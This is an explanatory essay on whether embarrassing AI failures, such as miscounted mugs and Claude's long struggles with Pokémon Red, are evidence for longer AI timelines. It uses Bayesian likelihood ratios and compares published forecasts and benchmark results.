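# Embarrassing AI Failures as Evidence about AI Timelines

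## Short and long timelines, and how a failure bears on them

AI timelines are forecasts of how long it will take for AI to transform the world, and people who argue about them often cite AI mistakes that a child would not make. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude, according to *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026). A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified all 17 million lines of the proof as correct (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Three days after that, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) reported that models from several companies had been shown a picture of coffee mugs and had failed to count the four with no steam rising from them.

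The mugs are an example of an embarrassing failure, in which a capable AI system fails at something most people find easy or expected it to do. Many observers take such failures to show that transformative AI is far off. They may be right about the date, but they are assuming, usually without saying so, that the failure was less likely if transformative AI is near than if it is far away.

### The two views

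On the short-timeline view, AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will more likely than not arrive within about five years of the date under discussion, while on the long-timeline view it will more likely than not take over ten. Someone who expects it in seven years holds neither view. The date matters because usage of these terms has changed a good deal. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay on planning under uncertainty, cites the policy researcher Helen Toner's observation that before ChatGPT a "short" timeline meant something like ten to twenty years. Most of that range would now count as long.

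The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, holds a strong form of the short view. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecasts that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. The term means roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than have a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. This is very nearly the milestone defined above.

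Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, currently holds the long view. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) gave Erdil's median for full automation as 2040 in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion between Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project published on 27 November 2026. This forecast fits the definition less closely because full automation is a wider milestone than the replacement of AI researchers, and Erdil could consistently expect the narrower one some years sooner. The two forecasters differ mostly because they disagree about how much automated AI research will accelerate itself.

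Both views spread their probability over many years. Forethought describes a forecast Kokotajlo made before the November update for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely year was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030, and the middle 80% of the distribution ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. Erdil's distribution in a 2023 comparison had the same general shape but stretched further into later years, and the two overlapped a lot. Forecasts this broad are compatible with almost any single failure, so one failure will hardly ever refute either view. It can shift the weight between them, and a standard rule determines by how much.

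### Bayes' rule and the likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule is a theorem of probability about how evidence should change a belief. It is easiest to use in terms of odds, that is, the probability of one hypothesis divided by the probability of another. Write L for the long view, S for the short view and F for the failure. Then

P(L | F) / P(S | F) = [P(L) / P(S)] × [P(F | L) / P(F | S)]

where P(F | L) is the probability of the failure if the long view is right. The left-hand side is the odds after the failure. The first factor on the right is the odds before it. The second factor is the likelihood ratio: the probability of the observation on the long view divided by its probability on the short view. An observation is diagnostic if this ratio is far from 1, because only then should it change the odds by much.

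Suppose an observer starts at even odds, with 50% on each view. Some model then fails at an easy task. The observer judges that the failure had a probability of 0.95 on the long view and 0.85 on the short view. The ratio is 0.95 / 0.85, or about 1.12, so the odds move from 1 to 1.12 and the long view rises from 50% to about 53%. Now change the judgement to 0.9 and 0.3. The ratio becomes 3, and the long view rises to 75%. (The numbers are illustrative, and the percentages assume that one of the two views is right. The odds need no such assumption.)

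The probability of the failure on the long view hardly differs between the two cases, and if anything is lower in the second. The cases differ in how unlikely the failure was on the short view. A sceptic who correctly predicted the failure has therefore shown little until we know whether people who expect short timelines predicted something else.

We can use the same numbers to calculate the effect of a success. In the first case, a success had a probability of 0.05 on the long view and 0.15 on the short view. That is a ratio of one third, so a success would have lowered the probability of the long view from 50% to 25%. An observer who thinks failure is nearly certain on either view should therefore update much more on a success than on a failure. In the second case, a success would have lowered the probability of the long view to 12.5%.

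Many small pieces of evidence can add up to a large one if they are independent. Patel reports that Erdil puts the chance of AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029 at around 20%, and that Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Moving somebody from even odds to Erdil's 20% takes evidence with a combined ratio of 4 against early arrival, which about a dozen independent failures with a ratio of 1.12 each would provide. But embarrassing failures tend to be related. Kelly and colleagues found that 73% of the wrong answers on their test involved visual perception. Once an observer knows that models misread pictures, another misread picture is expected whether timelines are short or long, so its ratio, given the earlier failures, will be close to 1. Twenty such failures perhaps provide only as much evidence as two independent ones.

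Observations of other kinds can have much larger ratios, and the forecast by Lifland and colleagues includes an example. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. Lifland and colleagues took this to imply that AI itself had sped progress up by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model-based forecast had given a speed-up that large by November 2026 a probability of under 4%. They kept the model and selected the simulated futures that matched the estimate. In those futures, the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. This method applies Bayes' rule to many hypotheses at once, weighting each by how well it fits the observation. The result is sensitive to the exact observation. When they added the condition that the speed-up in May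 had been only 1.2, the dates came out later, because that implied slower growth than was typical of the futures they had kept.

### Why "the system failed" is not enough

Applying the rule to an embarrassing failure requires two probabilities, and knowing only that a system failed does not determine either of them.

How a failure bears on timelines depends partly on when it happens. If a language model had got lost in a children's video game in 2023, hardly anyone on either side would have been surprised. But Erdil, a prominent holder of the long view, expects that by 2027 AIs will be able to beat any game on Steam, the online shop for computer games. The same failure at the end of 2027 would therefore count against his forecast. It would still favour the long view somewhat, because it would count more heavily against Kokotajlo, who expects superintelligence by then. Sceptics cannot treat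 every failure as support for their forecasts, though, since some of them expected AI to manage the task.

How much a failure tells us about timelines also depends on how it is described. "Some leading model sometimes gets an easy question about a picture wrong" had a probability close to 1 on both views in 2026, so its likelihood ratio is about 1. "The best models cannot answer easy questions about pictures" would be far more diagnostic, but it is false. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models on 544 elementary prompts, some in text alone and some with images. The best five answered 96% to 98% correctly at a single attempt. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently over repeated runs and closely related variants of each task. The best models can usually answer such questions, but not with complete consistency. Whether that favours the long view depends on how much consistency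 one thinks transformative AI requires.

The failure can also be described too narrowly. Nobody would have thought it likely beforehand that several models would miscount the steamless mugs in that particular picture, which is part of what makes the failure striking. But it was improbable on both views, and if it was equally improbable on both, the likelihood ratio is exactly 1 and the odds should not move, however surprising the failure was.

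How a failure bears on either view also depends on which version of the view is meant. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027, and many readers took it as a flat prediction. In November 2025 the forecasters added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely single year and that their medians were somewhat later. Their forecasts have also moved since. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for the point at which a leading AI company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering moved from late 2029 to mid 2028 in about three months. A failure that would embarrass someone who is sure of 2027 might be expected by someone whose median is 2030.

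Suppose an observer gives 50% to the long view and 25% to each of two versions of the short view, one in which the AI in question is one year away and one in which it is five years away. If the failure has a probability of 0.95 on the long view, 0.9 on the five-year version and 0.3 on the one-year version, then seeing it raises the long view to about 61% and the five-year version to 29%, and lowers the one-year version to 10%. The observer now has good reason to stop treating next year as a likely date. But anyone who reports the result as "the failure refutes short timelines" treats the two short versions as one, when the five-year version has become more likely.

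People also hold the long view for different reasons. Erdil and a colleague, Matthew Barnett, discussed their differing forecasts on a podcast from the research group Epoch AI. One topic was Moravec's paradox, the observation that what people find easy is often hard for machines and vice versa. People who expect long timelines because agency and common sense are hard for AI would consider failures of those abilities likely. Such failures are weaker evidence for a long view based on doubts about a runaway loop in AI research, because those doubts don't necessarily imply any particular blunder.

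These probabilities are judgements, and careful people may disagree about them. Asking three questions at least keeps their disagreement on the relevant issue.

1. Did both views expect this failure by this date?
2. Does the short view's route to transformative AI need the ability that was missing?
3. How did the failure come to notice?

The first question is about the two probabilities, and a forecast written down before the event is the best evidence for either. The second is whether the failure is relevant, since a real failure may not be. Kokotajlo, for example, expects limitations such as data inefficiency (needing far more examples than a person does) to disappear after AI has taken over AI research, so their presence today is only weak evidence against that version of the short view. The third is about selection. Kelly and colleagues built their test from prompts that at least one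 of five models had already got wrong and that reviewers had judged absurd for a leading model to fail, so the test was almost certain to include absurd failures on either view.

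## AI 2027's forecast of stumbling agents

*AI 2027*, a short-timeline scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published on 3 April 2025, forecast embarrassing AI failures for that year. Its opening chapter, "Mid 2025: Stumbling Agents", describes companies advertising the first AI agents as personal assistants that can order a burrito or add up the month's expenses, but few people use them. The agents look impressive in selected examples but are unreliable in practice, and people on Twitter swap stories about tasks "bungled in some particularly hilarious way". Coding agents get less publicity but have begun to save programmers hours or even days, and many companies find some use for agents despite their unreliability.

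Kokotajlo and colleagues thought 2027 was the most likely year for superhuman AI, and they predicted that agents would be laughably bad about two years before then. They also expected embarrassing failures to continue for some time. In their chapter on early 2026, the leading company's model knows more facts than any human but is bad at simple tasks that take a long time, such as beating a video game it has not played before. Claude's struggles with Pokémon Red fit this description well. In the scenario, AI is already speeding up that company's algorithmic research tenfold by July 2027, but sceptics still point out things that the newest public model can't do.

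### What the forecast was worth

AI 2027's forecast of stumbling agents was not very impressive as a prediction. The passage gives no failure rate and names no task that agents would bungle, and any product with enough users will produce some funny stories. The forecast could still have been wrong, since some company heads were promising more. *AI Agents have, so far, mostly been a dud* (Marcus, 2025) quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei as expecting AI in 2025 to do what a PhD student can. If AI had reached that level in every field, the forecast would have been badly wrong.

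But people on the other side of the timelines debate expected stumbling too. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of large language models, predicted on 1 January 2025 that agents would be "endlessly hyped throughout 2025 but far from reliable", except possibly in very narrow uses. Marcus and AI 2027 disagree about much else, but they published similar forecasts about three months apart. This is direct evidence that the likelihood ratio of a bungled burrito order was close to 1. If bungles had a probability of 0.97 on the long view and 0.95 on the short view, seeing them should raise an observer's confidence in the long view from 50% to about 50.5%.

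*Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* (2025), a mid-July post, criticized a public tracker for awarding the scenario "100% accuracy" for claims that were obvious, very general or already true on publication. That is a fair complaint, but anyone who dismisses the forecast as obvious can't consistently count the failures it described as evidence against short timelines.

What the passage does provide is a record. Without it, we might suspect people with short timelines of explaining each failure away afterwards.

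Coding agents as unhelpful as the shopping agents would have seriously undermined AI 2027's forecast, because the scenario's route to superhuman AI runs through coding and AI research. One result in 2025 pointed in that direction. In a randomised controlled trial by METR, open-source developers took longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use the AI tools of early 2025. This counted more against the scenario than any viral mistake did, and the AI Futures Project later conceded that, not knowing of the study, it had overestimated how much AI sped up work in early 2025.

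### How the numbers turned out

The chapter's footnotes also contained two testable forecasts. Agents would score 65% on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks on which OpenAI's Operator had scored 38% and skilled people about 70%, and 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems from the code-sharing site GitHub. *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* reported that the best scores in mid-July 2025 were 45.2% on OSWorld and about 75% on SWE-bench Verified. The post concluded that the scenario's dates were unlikely to be met, and guessed that self-improving AI would arrive in 2029 if everything took twice as long.

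One of the scenario's co-authors replied and mostly agreed. The co-author wrote that the results should move people towards slightly longer timelines, but that a few early data points could give only limited support to so strong a conclusion. The co-author also explained that "mid 2025" had meant the end of August, which the text had never made clear, and that the team's medians already ranged from roughly 2028 to 2033.

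By early October the gap had narrowed. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had reached 62% on OSWorld and 82% on SWE-bench in late September, and that a system built on GPT-5 had since reached 70% on OSWorld. Commenters objected that the OSWorld scores came from a revised version of the test and that the SWE-bench score relied on running many attempts in parallel. One commenter doubted that even a hardcore sceptic of *AI 2027* would have predicted a much larger error for 2025. Another, who more or less accepted that label, said their expectations diverged significantly from the scenario's only at the start of 2027. If so, even a precise forecast for 2025 could do little to distinguish the scenario's view from the sceptics'.

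The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), by Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, found that progress on the quantitative measures had run at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. On SWE-bench Verified, they counted a score of only 74.5% by mid-2025. They judged the passage about hilarious bungles "broadly accurate", though they said coding agents were possibly slightly more reliable than they had expected.

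An article in the newsletter Second Thoughts objected that benchmark scores and data centre construction were raising the 65% average, while the speed-up from AI was, by the forecasters' own estimate, only 17% of what they had predicted. This is a serious objection, because the speed-up matters most to the scenario's argument. One of the forecasters replied that AI companies' revenue, which is harder to dismiss than a benchmark, had since overtaken the forecast. In July 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo added a note to their grading that put the overall pace nearer 75%.

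In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, Marcus reached a similar verdict on the passage through different reasoning. He accepted the forecast of stumbling agents ("Let's give them this one") but disputed what comes next. He doubted that agents would be great at AI research by the end of 2025, or that they would have overcome their tendency to err. The second doubt is partly misplaced, since the scenario's model for early 2026 is still a "scatterbrained employee" who needs careful management. The first holds up better, since Lifland and Kokotajlo reported in February that AI was helping a good deal with coding but less with the rest of AI research.

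Marcus also multiplied the probabilities of the story's steps. If the story needs eight independent things to happen and each has a 5% chance, its probability is about 4 in 100 billion. The multiplication is correct, but it applies to the story and not to the short view. Lifland accepts that many of the details were individually unlikely. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, he puts the chance of AIs having the particular goals in the scenario at maybe 10% or 20%, and says the team forced itself to choose something specific. Transformative AI could arrive in 2027 by many other routes, and the probability of the short view is the sum over all the routes.

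### A bear case from March 2025

Marcus had a general distrust of language models. Thane Ruthenis's *A Bear Case* (2025), published a month before the scenario, gave a more precise account of why they fail, and if that account is right, the failures would be diagnostic.

Defenders of language models often point out that people's abilities are uneven too. Ruthenis replies that they are uneven in a different way. A person may be good at one field and hopeless at another, but a language model can be excellent at one task and bad at a very similar one in the same field, even when any human who could do the first could do the second. Ruthenis infers that a model is competent only at problems whose solutions appear in its training data and at problems very close to them. More training adds to these problems but leaves gaps between them. On this view, an agent on a long task eventually reaches a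 problem in one of the gaps, which is why software agents break down once the code becomes complex enough and game-playing agents get stuck in loops. Kaj Sotala later used these ideas in his own argument.

Ruthenis therefore expected that no known method of improving the models would be enough to produce general AI. He roughly guessed that general AI was 5 to 15 years away and needed a new idea, which might come at any time. That range includes dates on both sides of the line between the short and long views, so the essay was more an argument against language models leading to general AI than an argument for long timelines.

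Ruthenis did not expect longer chains of reasoning to lead to mathematics being "solved", but wrote that if they did, the consequences would be impossible to estimate and the other predictions might no longer hold.

Events since then have been far from what Ruthenis expected. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), which checks a set of forecasts for the year, notes that several AI systems achieved perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2026. A year earlier, the models that reached gold-medal standard had all failed the hardest problem. It also counts more than a dozen open research questions for which AI agents had found proofs or counterexamples that passed formal proof checkers. In November, Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude.

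Ruthenis didn't define "solving" mathematics, and plenty of open problems remain, so this may not qualify. But mathematicians had been trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis since 1859. Its proof was not in anybody's training data. If it was in the immediate surroundings of something in the training data, those surroundings are so large that the theory no longer predicts much. A defender could point out that a mathematician was working with the model, and Ruthenis does distinguish tools from autonomous innovators. Even so, an observer who gave the theory of scattered points significant weight in March 2025 should give it much less now.

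One part of Ruthenis's bear case still stands, the prediction that reinforcement learning would not generalise much beyond fields where answers are easy to check. Success in mathematics cannot refute it, because mathematics is the field where answers are easiest to check.

### Why training produces uneven ability

The usual explanation of a jagged profile also starts with checking. A language model first learns to predict text, and it becomes better at things that people write about at length. Companies then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times, some procedure scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. This training depends on the scoring. A program can cheaply mark a million attempts at a proof or a piece of code. Toner, in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, a talk from October 2025, contrasts this with business strategy,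 event planning and arranging children's summer camps. Nobody knows how to mark a million attempts at these tasks, even though they aren't intellectually harder than olympiad problems. A model can therefore get far more useful practice at one task than at another that seems equally difficult to a person.

Data widens the gap because companies that run short of human examples can generate more only in some fields. Marcus observes that we know how to generate mathematical problems and verify their answers, but not how to generate reliable data on what a 30% tariff would do to the world economy, a subject on which we barely know which questions to ask.

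Other differences appear when people put a trained model to work, such as whether a job's context can be turned into text. A code base is already text. Toner contrasts it with the job of a colleague at Georgetown University who manages grants. The colleague has to know how to use several awkward computer portals, which guidance documents are out of date, whom to ask for an exception, and whether that person prefers email or phone. None of this requires genius, but very little of it is written down where a model could read it.

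It also matters whether anybody is trying to make the model fail. Military systems and agents that read the open web have opponents, but a scientist using AI in the laboratory does not. Marcus cites a large test in which attackers defeated even the most secure agent 1.45% of the time. That error rate would be good for a research assistant but terrible for an agent with access to a bank account.

A third factor is whether the work is physical. Toner's husband is a chemist who builds parts that don't quite work at first and tinkers with them until they do, in a lab where a takeaway container is taped to one of the instruments. Robots are well suited to some materials research, but not to this kind.

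These causes are plausible, but they don't explain every failure. Toner's own first example is that the leading models of 2024 could answer about half of a set of PhD-level science questions but struggled to say whether two lines in a picture crossed once or twice. A program could grade that task instantly, the picture contains all the context, nobody is cheating, and there is nothing to learn along the way. More likely, the models struggled because they had little practice at the task and because of Moravec's paradox: perception takes a great deal of computation, which we don't notice because we perceive without effort. If that is right, a company could probably fix the problem by generating enough pictures of crossing lines. The failures with the portals at Georgetown would take much longer to fix, so they are better evidence about how soon AI can do people's jobs, even though the crossing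 lines are funnier.

Until recently nobody had a standard way to measure how uneven a model is. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose one. For each task i, take the model's score x, subtract the human average μ and divide by the human standard deviation σ:

z_i = (x_i − μ_i) / σ_i

Then cap z_i so that it cannot go beyond some limit in either direction, for example 3. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of these values over all N tasks, where z̄ is their mean:

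J = √[ (1/N) Σ (z_i − z̄)² ]

A model that is equally far above people at everything, or equally far below them, has a J of 0. In a worked example, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human average on a mathematics competition and 1.02 below it on a test of visual puzzles, which gives a J of 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored higher on both tests and more evenly, at 2.29 and 0.47 above the average, which gives a J of 0.91.

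Morris and colleagues offer this only as an illustration and leave measuring real models to later research. With two tasks, J is half the distance between them. Scores are also capped, so once a model reaches the limit in mathematics, further progress there no longer counts. Any improvement in its weak subjects will then make it look smoother, even if its actual lead in mathematics is growing. And a benchmark must be easy to mark, which excludes the tasks on which Toner expects models to lag. The fall from 1.50 to 0.91 is a reason to doubt that every gap is permanent, but it can't show that jaggedness in general is disappearing.

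### Whether unevenness means slow progress

Toner thinks lasting jaggedness is consistent with AI eventually beating people at most or all things, and with AI being very disruptive in the short run. She explicitly rejects the common conclusion that jagged AI will stay harmless, or at least slow. Some abilities may be so strong and cheap that companies can use them 100,000 times over, while others are still a struggle to use once. Such an economy would be turbulent, and Toner, who trained as a chemical engineer, compares it to hot and cold fluid mixing. The temperature eventually evens out, but until then the fluid swirls violently, and hot and cold patches persist until quite late.

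Toner criticizes forecasts that skip over the period when AI's abilities are uneven. Some people accept that companies will be slow to adapt to AI, but only until "drop-in remote workers" arrive that can do everything a human remote worker does. Others accept that AI is bad at various things, but only until it can automate AI research, after which it will make itself good at them. She also criticizes a chart by the forecaster Leopold Aschenbrenner that labels successive models as preschooler, elementary schooler and smart high schooler, then extends the line to an automated AI researcher. A model that can answer doctoral questions but can't count crossing lines doesn't fit anywhere on that scale. Toner grants that these people might be right, but she thinks they should argue that the unevenness will vanish instead of assuming it.

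She does not mention *AI 2027*, and her criticism fits it only in part. The scenario doesn't assume that models advance smoothly from one school age to the next, and its agents are scatterbrained well into 2026. But it does rely on automated research to remove their remaining weaknesses, so the forecast depends on whether jagged models are good at AI research. Much of that work seems to suit them, because code either runs or doesn't and a training run produces a number. Choosing which experiments deserve computing power, a skill forecasters call "research taste", is harder to grade. If models' taste lags far behind their coding, jaggedness will delay the scenario's most important step, the automation of AI research. Otherwise, models could automate AI research while remaining bad at grant administration.

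In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which the *AI 2027* forecasters published in August, Brendan Halstead mentions preliminary results from a group called P-Zero Research. They indicate that the model Opus 5 matches human experts in research taste on the group's "verifiable tasks". This is some evidence against a large lag, but it isn't conclusive, because one would expect a jagged model to do best on verifiable tasks.

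### How the forecasters moved their dates

If embarrassing failures were strong evidence for long timelines, they should have lengthened the forecasts of the people who had predicted 2027. Those forecasts did lengthen during 2025. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median dates for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and often gives reasons for them.

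| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Reasons recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | Kokotajlo: an argument about the gaps between benchmarks and real work. Lifland: the team's first timelines model |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | Kokotajlo: a conversation with the researcher Ryan Greenblatt. Lifland: corrections to the model, and METR's trial |
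| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Kokotajlo: progress somewhat slower than the scenario. Lifland: early results from a new model |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | Lifland: the new model, with adjustments |

The stated reasons for changing the forecasts don't include any viral mistake. The nearest thing to a failure among them is METR's trial, in which AI tools slowed programmers down, but that was a controlled measurement of the ability the scenario depends on. The record is incomplete, though, because Lifland admits forgetting why some earlier forecasts changed, and Kokotajlo suspects that events such as a slowdown in pretraining shaped the intuitions behind one change. A year of stories about bungled tasks could have influenced the forecasters in the same way without their writing it down.

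By April 2026, the AI Futures Project had reversed direction and moved its dates for the automation of coding earlier, citing longer measured time horizons and the progress of coding agents. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* moved them slightly earlier again and estimated that events were moving at 70–90% of the scenario's speed. It also introduced a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that AI currently doubled their speed, that the gain over working without AI was itself doubling every five months, and that full automation of coding would correspond to a speed-up of 20 times. The gain, which is the speed-up minus one, would have to grow from 1 to 19. On these estimates that takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, which puts full automation in the spring of 2028.

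Agents' mistakes affect this calculation only if they reduce the speed-up, as when a coding agent wastes a programmer's afternoon. An agent ordering the wrong burrito has no effect on it. Halstead thought that unreliable judgement and imperfect alignment might still become the bottleneck, but reasoned that the trend already reflected the harm they had done so far.

METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic was the largest single influence on the November forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Lifland and colleagues calculated that the speed-up from AI was now five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In February, this had been the measure on which the scenario looked worst.

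## Claude's attempts to finish Pokémon Red

In February 2025, an Anthropic employee began livestreaming Claude playing Pokémon Red, a children's game from 1996. Claude finished the game in May 2026, after more than a year of the kind of trouble that *AI 2027* described.

### The game and the harness

In Pokémon Red, the player walks around a cartoon country, catching monsters and training them to fight. According to TechRadar, the goal is to earn eight badges by beating bosses called gym leaders and then to defeat the Elite Four, a series of stronger opponents. Mazes and simple puzzles lie between the badges. A player who loses a battle returns to an earlier healing spot and can try again, so patience makes up for a lot of bad play.

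David Hershey, who runs the stream, wanted to see how Claude performed when working alone on a long project, according to The Information. When he set up Claude 3.0 Sonnet to play, it could not start the game. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did a little better, and Anthropic advertised the next model, 3.7 Sonnet, partly with a chart of how much further it got.

A language model only produces text, so it needs software, called a harness, to connect it to the game. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* (Bradshaw, 2025) describes the main parts of Hershey's harness. At each step, the harness sends Claude an annotated screenshot and facts read from the game's memory. Claude writes out its reasoning, often several paragraphs, and then chooses buttons to press or a visible spot to walk to. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the harness periodically replaces the history with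 a summary, and Claude keeps longer-lasting notes in files. In early 2025, a second copy of Claude also occasionally criticised the first one's play.

### From Mt. Moon to the Elite Four

Bradshaw wrote in *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* (March 2025) that Claude 3.7 Sonnet played "pretty badly". In its second public run, it took 78 hours to get out of Mt. Moon, a cave with a few levels, near the start of the game. Later, it never worked out that it needed to talk to a character called Bill. It walked in circles, went into the same buildings again and complained that the game might be broken. Hershey abandoned the run after 35,000 actions, or roughly 140 hours. By mid-April, Claude had taken about 215,000 actions in its third run and had only three badges.

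Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, also got three badges, and Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 got no further in the story. The models were stuck for months at two places. One was the hideout of a criminal gang called Team Rocket, where arrows on the floor send the player sliding. The other was the gym of a leader called Erika, which stands behind a tree the player has to cut down.

Opus 4.5 got past both in late 2025. It then spent just over 50,000 steps in the offices of a company called Silph Co., after needing only 29,000 for the whole game up to that point. A ruined mansion on Cinnabar Island took another 112,000. Opus 4.5 eventually collected all eight badges and entered Victory Road, the last cave before the Elite Four, where it got stuck again. It had used about 230,000 steps when Anthropic released Opus 4.6 and Hershey restarted the game.

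Opus 4.6 reached Victory Road in about 30,000 steps and then stayed there for months. Opus 4.7 got through Victory Road and finished the game after about 325 hours. It needed a couple of attempts at the final battles, and it bought healing items after losing a close one.

### Why Claude kept getting stuck

Claude's most basic problem was that it could hardly see. In early 2025, language models could not reliably tell doors, people and trees apart in pixel art. Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model* (2026) describes 3.7 Sonnet as effectively blind between frames, so that it had to work out its location again after each move. In April 2025, Bradshaw thought vision might be the main obstacle for both Claude and Gemini.

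Opus 4.5 recognised buildings and characters much better, but it often overlooked things it was not looking for. Outside Erika's gym, it spent four days, or about 8,000 steps, searching for an open path. It repeatedly walked past the tree it needed to cut, and at one point tried to cut through the roof. It then gave up and did other things, and when it came back 13,000 steps later, it found the tree almost at once. Its vision had not changed, so it got unstuck by leaving. In Silph Co., it needed a key that was on the floor, but it ignored floor items even though the harness labelled them. After several weeks, it picked up the key for no apparent reason.

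Claude also had trouble with memory. During its third run, 3.7 Sonnet lost a battle, woke up outside Mt. Moon, wrongly concluded that it had already got through the cave, and deleted its notes on the route. In the Cinnabar mansion, where switches open and close barriers, Opus 4.5 kept recording the wrong connections between switches and barriers and then relying on its notes. *Research Notes* (2025), a record of models from three companies playing in one home-made harness, describes a tool for attaching permanent labels to places on the map. The tool helped only marginally, though Claude stopped forgetting that it had already seen the healing centre.

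The notes got better over time. Late in the game, Opus 4.5 discovered that it had left behind an item it needed to push boulders. Failing to pick the item up had been bad planning, but Opus 4.5 was able to go back for it quickly by following directions in its earlier notes.

Claude also repeated itself. On its third run, 3.7 Sonnet knew that Route 4 leads to the next city, and the paths on both sides of Mt. Moon are called Route 4. It therefore looked for a way around the cave, although there isn't one, and whenever it wandered inside it lost battles on purpose to get back out. A person would have become bored, but Claude left only after about 69 hours, when the copy of Claude acting as critic pointed out the loop. By Opus 4.5, the model noticed repetition within its recent history much more quickly, and it got through Mt. Moon in a short time.

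Claude's planning was weak throughout. Bradshaw quotes a friend who observed that 3.7 Sonnet could train its monsters or move through the game, but not both at once, and who called executive function "an unsolved problem".

Victory Road shows how hard these causes are to separate. The player has to push boulders onto switches, which look like slightly unusual floor tiles. Opus 4.6 seemed unable to see them and solved the first puzzle by pushing the boulder onto every tile it could reach. But a viewer who followed the run closely reported that it sometimes noticed the odd tile and dismissed it as decoration. The viewer also recalled that it had once written down what a switch looked like, which helped with later puzzles until it deleted the note while tidying its files. If that is right, better vision alone would not have been enough. Opus 4.7 saw the switches and kept good notes on each solution,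 but still took nearly a day to work out that it should keep pushing one boulder to the left. It was also lucky to have thrown away the item that teaches a digging move, because earlier versions of Claude had used that move to escape from caves when they were stuck, which reset their progress.

The distinction between vision failures and memory failures matters for timelines because automating AI research requires remembering which experiments have already failed, but not reading pixel art.

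### How much the harness contributes

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, finished Pokémon Blue in May 2025, a year before Claude finished the nearly identical Red. Gemini had much more help. Joel Zhang, a software engineer unaffiliated with Google, gave it a text map of the areas it had explored and a second copy of Gemini that only found paths. Claude's navigation tool could only take it to places on the screen, while Gemini's could take it halfway across a map. Zhang also changed the harness during the run, adding the pathfinder in April. Gemini used it to solve the maze in Team Rocket's hideout, the building where one Claude model after another got stuck. When asked why Gemini had done so much better than Claude, Zhang answered, "Better framework, in my opinion."

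That first victory took about 106,500 actions. A second, with a newer version of Gemini and a more developed harness, took 36,801. OpenAI's o3 then finished Red in about 18,000 with its own elaborate harness. Zhang later gave Gemini less and less help. Around March 2026, Gemini won with a harness comparable to Claude's, although it could still write its own programs to find paths. Under roughly equal conditions, Gemini's lead over Claude was about two months instead of twelve.

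Even the Claude models did not play under equal conditions. Hershey removed the critic and some hints over time, which made the game harder, but he also labelled the sliding tiles as obstructions, which made the hideout easier. For Opus 4.7, he added tools for zooming in on the screen and saving screenshots, and let the model enter longer sequences of buttons in one step. The zoom was probably not decisive, because Opus 4.7 could see the switches without it. But the longer sequences make its step count not comparable with those of earlier models. Nobody knows how Opus 4.6 would have done in the newer harness. Bradshaw estimated that a rigorous test would need at least ten complete games per model and might take a year, by which time there would be newer models to test.

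*The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) got around this by testing only the beginning of a game. Five models played Pokémon Emerald up to the first gym in the same harness. Gemini 3 Flash took 2 hours 24 minutes on average, and average human players took 1 hour 22 minutes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took between 6 hours 25 minutes and 20 hours 45 minutes. If one model's times can differ by a factor of three under identical conditions, a single livestreamed run is a very noisy measurement. Without any harness, the leading models completed almost nothing.

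With enough help, the player hardly needs to be a language model. *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* (Downing, 2026) describes a system that finished the game in under a week by picking from lists of options, with Claude Opus 5 advising it when it got stuck.

People disagree about whether using a strong harness is cheating. One defender of Gemini's win pointed out that companies using AI also employ developers who notice where it fails and add special handling. That is true, so weak models can be useful sooner than their unaided play suggests. But a system that needs an engineer to find and fix each new problem has not replaced the engineer, let alone the best AI researchers. Gemini writing its own pathfinding programs is better evidence for short timelines than Gemini receiving a pathfinder from Zhang.

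### FireRed from screenshots alone

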